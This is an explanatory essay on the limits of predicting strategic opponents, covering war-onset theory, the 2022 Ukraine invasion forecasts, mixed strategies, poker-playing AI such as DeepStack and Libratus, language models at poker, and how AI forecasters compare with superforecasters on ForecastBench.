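In statistics, the error term is the part of an outcome that a model's variables do not explain. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that the outbreak of war belongs in this term. If two sides, A and B, both know that B has a strong army, A will demand less, so B's strength changes the terms of the deal but gives neither side a reason to fight. Only something that at least one side failed to foresee can make A demand too much.

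Gartzke compares this to poker. If everyone could see all the cards, players with losing hands would never bet, and there would be no contest. He also notes the similarity to financial markets, where only surprises move prices.

Forecasters can do well at identifying countries that won't fight, because most countries have no serious dispute or no means of attacking each other. But Gartzke expected predictions of which crises would become wars to be little better than chance. In his numerical example, the risk of war was 50% whenever the conditions for it were present.

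That figure was a mistake, which he later corrected with a co-author. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, point out that A should allow for its own war costs when it chooses a demand. If war costs A $20 and costs B any amount from zero to $C$ with equal probability, the risk of war is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{10}{C}.$$

The risk is 30% if B's maximum possible cost is $50, 10% if it is $25, and zero if it is $20.

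The correction weakens the original pessimism. If the risk varies with costs, a forecaster who can estimate those costs could tell dangerous crises from safer ones. Coletta and Gartzke doubt that researchers can measure them well enough to test the model cleanly. The model also assumes that leaders' beliefs are right on average. If leaders are usually too optimistic about war, an outsider who knows this can predict more wars than the leaders can.

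### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

International relations scholars have a mixed record of predicting Russian attacks on Ukraine. Good Authority reports that in a poll of 905 scholars in late February 2014, just before Russian forces moved into Crimea, only 14% expected a military intervention. In a poll that opened in December 2021, Peterson, Tierney and Powers (2022) asked scholars in the United States whether Russia would use force against Ukrainian troops or additional Ukrainian territory within a year. According to Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% didn't know.

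The later result is less impressive than it looks, because a small operation would also have counted. Timofeev (2022) recalls in *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen* that most experts in Russia and abroad thought a full-scale invasion extremely unlikely.

US and British intelligence foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that, according to US officials, US agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. By October 2021 they thought a major attack was likely. Later they saw other signs, such as units that stayed in Belarus after an exercise and blood supplies moving towards the border.

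Even these agencies were trying to predict a decision that, as far as they could tell, Vladimir Putin had not made. In December the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the intelligence showed that Putin was still undecided, and this remained the dominant view into January. Officials suggested 20 January and 16 February as possible dates for an attack. The warning had come about four months before the attack on 24 February, but President Biden did not say he was convinced it would happen until less than a week before.

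Missing facts don't fully explain why others disagreed. The US shared intelligence with its allies, and some of it was public. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), a question that opened on a crowd-forecasting site on 10 December, already mentioned in its background text a US report of Russian plans to invade with 175,000 troops. French military intelligence knew about the build-up but thought that conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin saw it the same way. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also thought an invasion would be irrational. One of his intelligence advisers believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

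The American success is consistent with Gartzke's argument, because he allows for forecasts by outsiders who have access to a state's private information. His argument also fits the outcome, which almost everyone failed to predict. Putin and many Western analysts expected little resistance. The secretary of Ukraine's security council recalled a warning that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. Putin might have demanded less if he had known how hard Ukraine would fight, or how badly his own army would perform.

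A rival explanation is that the two sides couldn't trust any deal to last. Smith (2024) argues that the invasion arose from this kind of commitment problem, in which a state that expects to become weaker would rather fight now than negotiate later from a worse position. Sharing every secret would not prevent such a war, and observers could foresee it even if neither side could negotiate a way out. Gartzke thought these wars were rare. We can't tell from one invasion how common they are, but his limit on prediction doesn't apply to them.

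Rosa and Benati model Russia, Ukraine and the US with its NATO allies as players in a game. In their model, each player had a clearly best choice in 2014, but in 2022 hidden information led to a solution in mixed strategies. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. In the model, the 2014 crisis looks more predictable, yet scholars predicted it less accurately than the 2022 crisis. They may have misjudged what each side wanted, which is easier to work out afterwards.

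A mixed strategy in a model can describe a leader's choice even if the leader didn't choose at random. The game theorist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that the same probabilities can arise when each player makes a definite choice based on small private differences in what they want. To an opponent who can't observe those differences, the choice looks random.

### Matching pennies

Some players do have good reason to choose at random. In the game of matching pennies, a predictor and an evader each show heads or tails at the same moment. The predictor wins $1 from the evader if the coins match and loses $1 if they differ. If the evader shows heads with probability $p$, the predictor can win a share $p$ of rounds by always showing heads, or $1-p$ by always showing tails. The predictor's best rate is therefore

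$$\max(p,\,1-p),$$

which is lowest, at 50%, when $p$ is one half. An evader who shows heads 60% of the time lets the predictor win 60% of rounds.

The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. A predictor facing an evader who plays this way will win only half the rounds on average, even with knowledge of the plan, a record of every earlier round and unlimited computing power. No forecast of the next coin can have an expected Brier score below 0.25.

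This limit depends on the source of the randomness. A predictor who worked out that the evader was following the digits of pi could win every time.

Equilibrium doesn't always hold accuracy down to 50%. Goeree and Holt (2001) studied a version in which the predictor earns 80 for a match and 40 otherwise, while the evader earns 40 for a match and 80 otherwise. They then raised the predictor's reward for matching on heads to 320. The evader should now show heads less often, until the predictor gains equally from either choice. If $q$ is the evader's probability of heads, this means

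$$320q + 40(1-q) = 40q + 80(1-q),$$

so $q$ is one eighth. Anyone who forecasts tails for the evader will be right 87.5% of the time, but the predictor can't profit from knowing this. As with market prices, a forecast can be accurate without giving an advantage.

### Learning to predict an opponent

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that players who meet repeatedly can learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs are good enough. In the model, each player knows their own payoffs, sees every past move, and starts with probabilities for the strategies the opponent might use. Players update these probabilities by Bayes' rule and choose the strategy that maximises their own expected payoff over the whole game.

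The crucial assumption is that no player initially rules out anything that could really happen. Giving the opponent's actual strategy some positive probability, however small, is enough to meet it. The players' forecasts of future play then become accurate, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, though, an accurate forecast is usually just "50% heads", so the players still can't predict which side the next coin will show.

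Nachbar (1997) showed that the assumption about beliefs is hard to satisfy. Suppose each player can learn to predict any strategy on some broad list, and the two players' lists are similar. Nachbar proved that in many repeated games the best response to such beliefs is not on the list. As a rough illustration, imagine each player expects the other to follow a program no longer than a certain length. A program that learns to predict and beat all of those will tend to be longer than any of them. If both players reason this way, each uses a strategy that the other never considered.

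The result doesn't rule out every set of beliefs. Players who both start out expecting equilibrium play can satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's assumption, but then they haven't learned to predict each other from experience.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, obtained a stronger result by adding small random amounts to the payoffs in games like matching pennies. Perfectly rational players who see only their own payoffs and each other's actions can't learn to predict each other in these games, whatever learning rule they use.

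The proof relies on the fact that a rational player chooses at random only when both choices are exactly equally good. When the payoffs are slightly altered and the player has a definite forecast of what the opponent will do, one choice is almost always a little better, so the player is certain to make it. An opponent who had learned to predict well would foresee that choice and exploit it, which would give the player a reason to change. The forecasts therefore remain badly wrong some of the time, however long the game lasts.

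The problem arises partly because the players are perfectly rational. Foster and Young later showed that nearly rational players can stay close to equilibrium most of the time if they occasionally discard a theory of their opponent that fits badly. These results, like the contest between the forecaster and the contrary chooser, also concern opponents who can reason about each other on roughly equal terms, so they do not rule out a much better player predicting a weak one.

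### How predictable people are

People are bad at choosing randomly. When psychologists ask them to invent a sequence of coin tosses, they typically switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, because long runs don't look random to them. A predictor who always guesses the opposite of the last choice would then be right about 60% of the time. This is useful in a repeated game, but forecasting a switch with 60% probability instead of 50% only lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24.

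Professional athletes are better at being unpredictable. Walker and Wooders (2001) studied serves in ten important tennis matches and found that players won about equally often whether they served to the left or the right, as equilibrium requires, but switched direction too often for their serves to be random. Palacios-Huerta (2003) found no such pattern in 1,417 football penalties. Penalty takers have much longer between kicks, which may make it easier to avoid reacting to the last one.

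People also depart from equilibrium in predictable ways when payoffs change. In Goeree and Holt's game, the predictor should choose heads half the time whatever the reward for matching on heads, because that reward doesn't affect the evader's payoffs. But 8% of predictors chose heads when the reward was 44, 48% when it was 80, and 96% when it was 320. The evaders seem to have anticipated that predictors would be drawn to the large prize, since only 16% of evaders chose heads when the reward was 320.

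Machine-learning models can find subtler patterns of this kind. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, each described by a small table of payoffs. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. It also helped show that people reason less well about their opponents when the table is more complicated. The players faced each game for the first time and had no chance to adapt to a predictor.

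Centaur covers a wider range of behaviour. Binz and colleagues (2025) made it by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. They then tested it on people who weren't in the training data. To predict each choice, it could use the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57% for the choice each person made.

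The improvement means that some of the specialised models' error was avoidable, but not that Centaur could predict an opponent in a serious contest. Many of the experiments involved learning, memory or gambles, and most participants had no reason to hide their next choice.

### When people know that someone is predicting them

Older experiments come closer to a real contest. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played matching pennies against colleagues and visitors. It looked for patterns in how they responded to winning and losing, and it won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%, which is a small edge but far too large to be luck over that many rounds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. He reported that it was right about 70% of the time, although one student held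 it to 50%, no better than chance.

Modern models would presumably find more patterns than Hagelbarger's machine did, but people can also learn to remove them. Neuringer (1986) had people generate random sequences and told them how their sequences scored on several statistical tests. With enough practice, their sequences became indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers on those tests. The sequences could still have contained patterns that the tests didn't measure.

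Even monkeys become less predictable when an opponent exploits their habits. Daeyeol Lee and colleagues (2004) had rhesus monkeys play matching pennies against a computer. When the computer chose at random, the monkeys strongly favoured one side, which did not reduce their expected rewards. When it began to exploit patterns in their past choices, they spread their choices more evenly but still tended to repeat choices that had won. Their play became nearly random once the computer exploited that tendency too. A model trained on the monkeys' early choices would have greatly overestimated how predictable they would be once predictability reduced their rewards.

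The same could happen to forecasts of human opponents based on experiments in which nobody was trying to be unpredictable. It is unclear how much accuracy a model like Centaur would lose, because a fair test would have to show people its predictions, pay them for proving it wrong and run long enough for both sides to adapt. People can also toss a real coin instead of trying to outguess the model. Few governments would decide whether to invade a country that way, but they can easily use random numbers to choose patrol routes and to select what to inspect or audit for tax.

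## Poker and other games with hidden information

Poker players hide their cards and bluff at random, so an opponent's hand is hard to infer from the betting. Computers have nevertheless beaten the best human players at two-player poker since 2017, by calculating how to act without knowing the opponent's cards.

### A game with three cards

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn analysed a form of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put $1 into the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player can bet another $1 or check, which means passing. After a bet, the second player calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check or bet $1. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

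Kuhn poker has many equilibria, and *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) lists them all. In every one, the first player never opens with a bet when holding a queen, and bets with a jack one third as often as with a king. The table shows the equilibrium in which the first player always bets with a king.

| Card | First player opens | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, facing a bet | Second player, after a check |
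|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets 1/3 of the time | Folds | Folds | Bets 1/3 of the time |
| Queen | Checks | Calls 2/3 of the time | Calls 1/3 of the time | Checks |
| King | Bets | – | Calls | Bets |

A bet with a jack is a bluff, because the jack loses if the other player calls. Suppose the second player holds the queen and sees a bet. The first player was equally likely to get the jack or the king, but bets every king and only a third of jacks, so the chance that the bet is a bluff is

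$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Folding loses $1. Calling wins $2 a quarter of the time and loses $2 otherwise, which also averages to a loss of $1. Even knowing the first player's entire strategy, the second player can do no better than forecast a 25% chance of a jack, with an expected Brier score of 0.19. More thinking can't improve the forecast, because the first player makes the same bet with either card.

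The second player's calls remove the profit from bluffing in the same way. A first player who holds a jack loses $1 by checking. If the first player bluffs instead, the second player always calls with a king and calls a third of the time with a queen, so the bluff also loses $1 on average.

Averaging over the six possible deals gives the value of the game to the first player. In the order jack against queen, jack against king, queen against jack, queen against king, king against jack and king against queen, it is

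$$\frac{1}{6}\left(-\frac{2}{3} - \frac{4}{3} + 1 - \frac{5}{3} + 1 + \frac{4}{3}\right) = -\frac{1}{18}.$$

The first player therefore loses about 5.6 cents a hand because they have to act first. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) notes that every equilibrium of the two-player game has the same expected profit, although some reveal much more than others. In the table's equilibrium, a second player with the queen can infer from a check that the first player has the jack. In another equilibrium, the first player always opens with a check, which reveals nothing. The first player loses 1/18 of a dollar a hand in both, because a second player with the queen can't make any extra money from knowing about the jack.

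Bluffing at the wrong rate increases the first player's loss. If the first player follows the table but never bluffs, the best opponent folds the queen to every bet, and the loss doubles to 2/18 a hand. If the first player bluffs with every jack, the best opponent calls with the queen, and the loss rises to 5/18. A strategy's exploitability is how much a perfect opponent could win from it beyond the game's equilibrium value. It is 1/18 for never bluffing and 4/18 for always bluffing.

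### Learning from regret

Larger games need an algorithm, and the standard one works with information sets, which are groups of positions that a player can't tell apart. In Kuhn poker, "I hold the queen and my opponent has bet" is an information set with two positions, one for each card the opponent might hold. The player has to use the same plan in both. The game has 12 information sets, six for each player.

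Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) finds an equilibrium by having a program play against itself for many rounds:

1. In the first round, give every action in each information set the same probability.
2. For each information set, calculate how much each action would earn against the opponent's current strategy. Weight the possible positions by how likely the deal and the opponent's actions are to lead there, as if the player had been trying to reach that point. The result is the action's counterfactual value.
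3. Subtract the value of the player's current mix of actions. The difference is the regret for not having always chosen that action. Add it to a running total.
4. In the next round, choose each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, go back to equal probabilities.
5. After many rounds, use the average of all the strategies played so far.

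In the first round of Kuhn poker, a bet is equally likely to come from a jack or a king. Calling with the queen therefore breaks even on average, while folding loses $1, so the program switches to always calling with it. It also switches to bluffing with every jack, because opponents folded half the time in the first round. In the second round those bluffs lose $2 each, since queens and kings now always call. By the third round the program bluffs with only 37.5% of jacks. The strategies keep fluctuating, but their average approaches an equilibrium.

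Total regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds $T$, so

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the game and its stakes. A tenfold reduction in the guaranteed error takes a hundred times as many rounds. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, low regret also means low exploitability. If neither player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, then neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by abandoning the average strategies, according to *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016).

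### Why a position can't be solved on its own

Unlike a chess program, which can find a good move from the current board alone, a poker program must also account for what else the players might have done earlier, even in a game with only three cards.

Suppose a program plays second, holds the queen, faces a bet and tries to solve only the rest of the hand. It correctly estimates a 25% chance that the bet is a bluff. Calling and folding both lose $1 on average, so the program's calculation rates always folding as highly as calling a third of the time. But a first player who expected the program to always fold could bluff with every jack, check every king and win 1/9 of a dollar per hand instead of losing 1/18. The right calling rate depends on bluffs that the first player could have made with a different card.

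*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to solve the rest of a hand without solving the whole game again. The program stores the probability that it would have reached this point with each of its own possible hands, which players call its range. It also stores a limit on how much the opponent should be able to earn with each possible hand, then looks for a strategy that keeps the opponent within those limits. In the example, the first player loses $1 by checking with a jack, so the second player's strategy must not let the first player do better by bluffing. Always folding fails because the first player would then lose only 50 cents on average by bluffing with a jack.

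Other games make it harder to decide which positions matter. In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) show two positions that look unrelated but are connected by at least nine levels of "I think that you think" reasoning. A full solution from either position would have to consider the other. Up to 10¹⁸ positions can be connected in this way, so their program leaves out those that matter only at higher levels. This usually works, but it gives up the theoretical guarantee.

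### From Cepheus to Pluribus

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the other players, who bet in rounds as the cards are dealt. Players measure results in big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Someone who folds every hand against one opponent loses 75 by this measure. Strong professionals win around 5, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

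Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, essentially solved the two-player game with fixed bet sizes in 2015. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts that game at 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states. The team used a faster version of CFR and as much computing as one processor core would do in about 900 years. Even a perfect opponent could win only about 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands against Cepheus.

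No-limit hold'em, where players can bet as much as they have in front of them, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Older programs grouped similar hands and bets until about 10¹⁴ situations remained, solved this smaller game and applied the solution to the full one. Moravčík and colleagues cite a test in which a simple program built to exploit weaknesses could beat four of these older programs by more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

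DeepStack recalculates its strategy whenever it has to act. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth after that. The team trained the network on about 11 million randomly generated situations. During play, each calculation took less than five seconds on a single graphics card. The exploiting program won nothing from DeepStack, though a better one might have won something.

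Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, calculated a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and refined it during each hand. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains that the program made its refined strategy for the later part of a hand fit the strategy for the whole game, rather than solving that part in isolation. Two years later, their program Pluribus extended the approach to six players.

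| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin (big blinds per 100 hands) | Computing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2016 match) | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 49 | Over 1.5 million core-hours |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 leading specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 | 15 to 25 million core-hours |
| Pluribus (2019) | 5 professionals at the same table | 10,000 | 4.8 | About 12,400 core-hours |

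The figures for Libratus's computing use are rough. Communications of the ACM reported about 25 million core-hours, including computation during the match, while *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives over 15 million.

DeepStack won by the largest margin, but against weaker opponents. They had described themselves as professionals, and only 11 of the 33 finished their 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. Libratus played top specialists in the two-player game over 20 days and beat each of them. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker because its margin was only about twice its standard error. Pluribus played six-player poker, in which an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average.

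It is hard to say how much of this progress came from calculating during play. Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, lost to professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands in 2015. Tuomas Sandholm, who led both projects, credited better algorithms for preparing before the match, refining the strategy during a hand and fixing weaknesses in the background. All three changed between the two matches.

### How many hands separate skill from luck

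A player's expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of hands played, while the typical swing from luck grows with the square root of that number. Skill therefore eventually outweighs luck, but this can take a very long time.

DeepStack's raw winnings were a little over four standard errors above zero, which implies that the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of roughly 25 big blinds. A strong professional who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands gains only 0.05 per hand. For that gain to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, the player needs

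$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 25}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 960{,}000 \text{ hands}.$$

At 200 hands an hour, playing 960,000 hands takes 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time play. Even then, a player who is exactly this good has only a 50% chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% requires about two million hands. After 10,000 hands, the better player is behind about 42% of the time.

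Researchers reduce the number of hands they need by removing luck they can measure. In duplicate poker, they deal the same cards twice with the seats swapped, so both sides get the same good and bad hands. The Libratus match used a version of this method with pairs of human players.

A method called AIVAT goes further. Whenever a new card appears, or a program with a known strategy makes a random choice, AIVAT estimates how much that event changed a player's expected winnings and subtracts the change. These changes average zero, so the correction doesn't favour either side. In the DeepStack match, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%. A reduction that large would cut the number of hands the strong professional needs from 960,000 to about 22,000. The corrected margin was 48.6 big blinds per 100 hands, close to the raw 49.2, and was more than 20 standard errors from zero.

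### Stratego, fog-of-war chess and Diplomacy

Texas hold'em has relatively little hidden information. A player who sees their own two cards knows that the opponent has one of 1,225 possible hands. Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best humans at Stratego. It learned from 163 million games against itself, which cost a few thousand dollars. A second network then learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements from these guesses, plays out its options under each one and shifts towards moves that do well on average.

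Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The researchers had told Niemeijer that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness over three weeks and reuse whatever he found. This makes the result more impressive than the same score against a player with no chance to prepare. The large margin is also unusual because strong Stratego players randomise heavily, which normally keeps margins between top players small.

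Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for fog-of-war chess, beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4. It runs on ordinary consumer hardware. The program keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, often up to a million, and before each move it analyses a few hundred of them chosen at random.

Tests of Obscuro give cleaner evidence than the poker matches about the value of search during play, because Zhang and Sandholm changed only the thinking time. With an eighth of a second per move, Obscuro scored 56.4% against a copy of itself given half as long. With 16 seconds, it scored 52.3% against a copy given eight, so doubling the time still helped, but by less.

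Tests of Obscuro also showed that a program can randomise too much. Obscuro normally chooses among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that this is safe. It scored 70.2% against a version without these restrictions. Randomising protects against an opponent who could predict a fixed choice, but it can also lead the program to play a weaker move whose value it has overestimated.

A newer program trained for seven days on four graphics cards to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which much of the map is hidden. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that the program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

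Diplomacy is closer to politics than poker is. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Everyone can see the board, so the main secrets are other players' plans and conversations. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It combined a language model for negotiation with a planner that predicted what the other players would do.

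Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, couldn't rely on self-play alone. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average against any opponent. But a Diplomacy player needs allies, and a program that has only played against itself may negotiate in ways that humans don't understand or trust. Meta therefore trained Cicero on records of human games. Cicero's result was well short of the clear victories that programs have won in Stratego and two-player poker.

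### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models know a lot about poker but play it much worse than specialised programs. Provost and colleagues had models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that stays close to equilibrium. They used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. The table adds a later result from Li and colleagues against the same opponent:

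| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert guidance | −5.7 |

Some of the errors have nothing to do with hidden information. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as matching. In the last row, software written by experienced players describes the situation, retrieves advice for it and restricts the model to reasonable actions. This cut the loss from 13.2 to 5.7, so much of the loss was avoidable without seeing any more cards, though part of the improvement came from the experts who wrote the advice.

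The models also play too predictably. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening bet, it raised only with its best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could fold to those raises and save money. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so the table doesn't show how much more an observant opponent could win.

Language models find it easier to beat each other than to beat GTO Wizard AI. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 900,000 hands among ten models, dealing every sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 won 17.6 big blinds per 100 hands against the other models but lost 22.3 per 100 to GTO Wizard AI. The two tests used different stacks and instructions, but most of the gap is probably because GTO Wizard AI is a stronger opponent.

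*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates language models on ten games, including two-player no-limit poker. The ratings only compare models with one another, so they don't show how far the best models of late 2026 remain from equilibrium play. That gap has probably narrowed further, given the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5.

### Playing well without seeing the cards

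More computation helps in poker even though the cards are hidden. A player can't determine the opponent's hand without more information, but finding the best way to play against all the hands they might have is largely a matter of computation. Working out a strategy for no-limit hold'em took millions of core-hours but required no facts beyond the rules.

A superhuman poker program can win without knowing what its opponent is holding. DeepStack doesn't even keep a running estimate of the opponent's likely hands. It plays so that no hand can earn the opponent much more than it should, and profits when the opponent makes mistakes. Libratus won about 0.15 big blinds per hand on average, while luck typically moves the result of a single hand by more than a hundred times that amount. The result of the next hand was therefore unpredictable, even though Libratus could be expected to come out ahead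 over enough hands.

Equilibrium play profits from only some mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, it only breaks even against someone who always makes the same choice. In poker, it wins because people also make bets and calls that lose money against any sound strategy.

Computing can recover some information about hidden cards when the opponent plays badly. In Kuhn poker, if an opponent who bluffs at the equilibrium rate bets, the best possible forecast gives a 25% chance that the card is a jack, for an expected Brier score of 0.19. If the opponent never bluffs, a bet reveals the king and the score falls to zero. Finding such habits takes data and analysis, and many of GPT-5.3's raises would be easier to read than an expert's.

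### What poker has and politics lacks

These methods depend on fixed rules. A poker program can list every legal action and every card the opponent might hold, and the known deck determines the odds of each hand before anyone bets. In Fearon's model of war, state A similarly knew there was a 30% chance that its opponent was resolute. Real governments have nothing like a deck from which to calculate that figure, and an opponent may do something nobody had listed, such as form a new alliance or use a new weapon.

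Designers of poker programs also know what each player wants. A chip is worth the same to both sides, and one player's gain is the other's loss. By contrast, French analysts in 2022 misjudged how Putin saw the drawbacks of conquering Ukraine. A program given the wrong payoffs could have made the same mistake, even if it had solved the game perfectly. When both sides can gain from a deal, as in most negotiations, a player using a strategy that is safe in poker may miss agreements that a more trusting player would reach.

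Game-playing programs also benefit greatly from practice. Sokota and colleagues think their approach could work for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Ataraxos could play 163 million games because a computer can use the rules of Stratego to work out exactly what follows from every move. Nobody can replay the July 1914 crisis to find out whether a different warning would have stopped the war. A program can practise on a simulated crisis millions of times, but it then learns the simulator's assumptions about how leaders behave, including the wrong ones.

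Repetition also makes a small advantage valuable. A poker professional can lose thousands of hands and still come out ahead over a career. A government may face a particular crisis only once, so if state A's demand leads to war, it can't offset the loss over many later rounds.

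## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. In mid-2025, professional forecasters still beat them easily. There is almost no evidence about how the two compare on questions that take years to resolve.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters consist of ordinary language models and a scaffold, a program that takes the models through a series of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post from July 2026, describes the system built by the startup Cassi AI. The system splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, collects documents and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and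 produces the final probability.

FutureSearch's system, which the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten tried for $8, works in a similar way. He asked it how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five it gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that any treatment would have to pass trials, and that many people wouldn't bother to use it. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all three could be making the same mistake.

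The instructions for an AI forecaster can be simple. Metaculus gives its own bots a question and a summary of the news, then asks them to write down how much time is left until the outcome is known, what would happen if nothing changed, and one way each answer could come about. It also reminds them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

Many systems run a model several times and take the median or average. Some then recalibrate the result with a formula fitted to their past forecasts:

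$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If past forecasts were too cautious, $b$ will be above 1. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1.5$, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and one of 90% becomes 96%. Like any such correction, the formula does not change resolution.

### How answers leak into tests on past events

The quickest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened, but an AI may have learned the outcomes, such as past interest rates, in training. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) write in *ForecastBench-Sim* that a competitive benchmark can't rely on the training cutoff dates that developers report. An AI that can search the web may also find the outcome on a page that the search engine dates to before the event but that was edited afterward.

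Even a few leaked answers can decide a close comparison. In its developers' tests on two sets of ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, an AI system called the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. A system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would also have scored 0.108 if it had found the answers to 3% of the questions. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of the system's search results, but it reads many results for each question, so the share of questions affected could be higher. They also ran a live test against market prices, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

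An earlier claim that AI had beaten human forecasters did not hold up. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that their system had beaten Metaculus's human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.093 to the crowd's 0.095 (lower is better). But it was ahead only after they recalibrated its forecasts and not the crowd's, and another researcher couldn't reproduce the result on different questions. Live tests prevent answers from leaking into the forecasts because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, but researchers have to wait for the events.

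### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test with 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events.

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions in July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. The comparison therefore relies on adjusting scores for question difficulty. For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's.

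*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives October 2025 Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model (lower is better). By early 2026 the gap was 0.017, which the Forecasting Research Institute equated with about a year of AI progress. The institute expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

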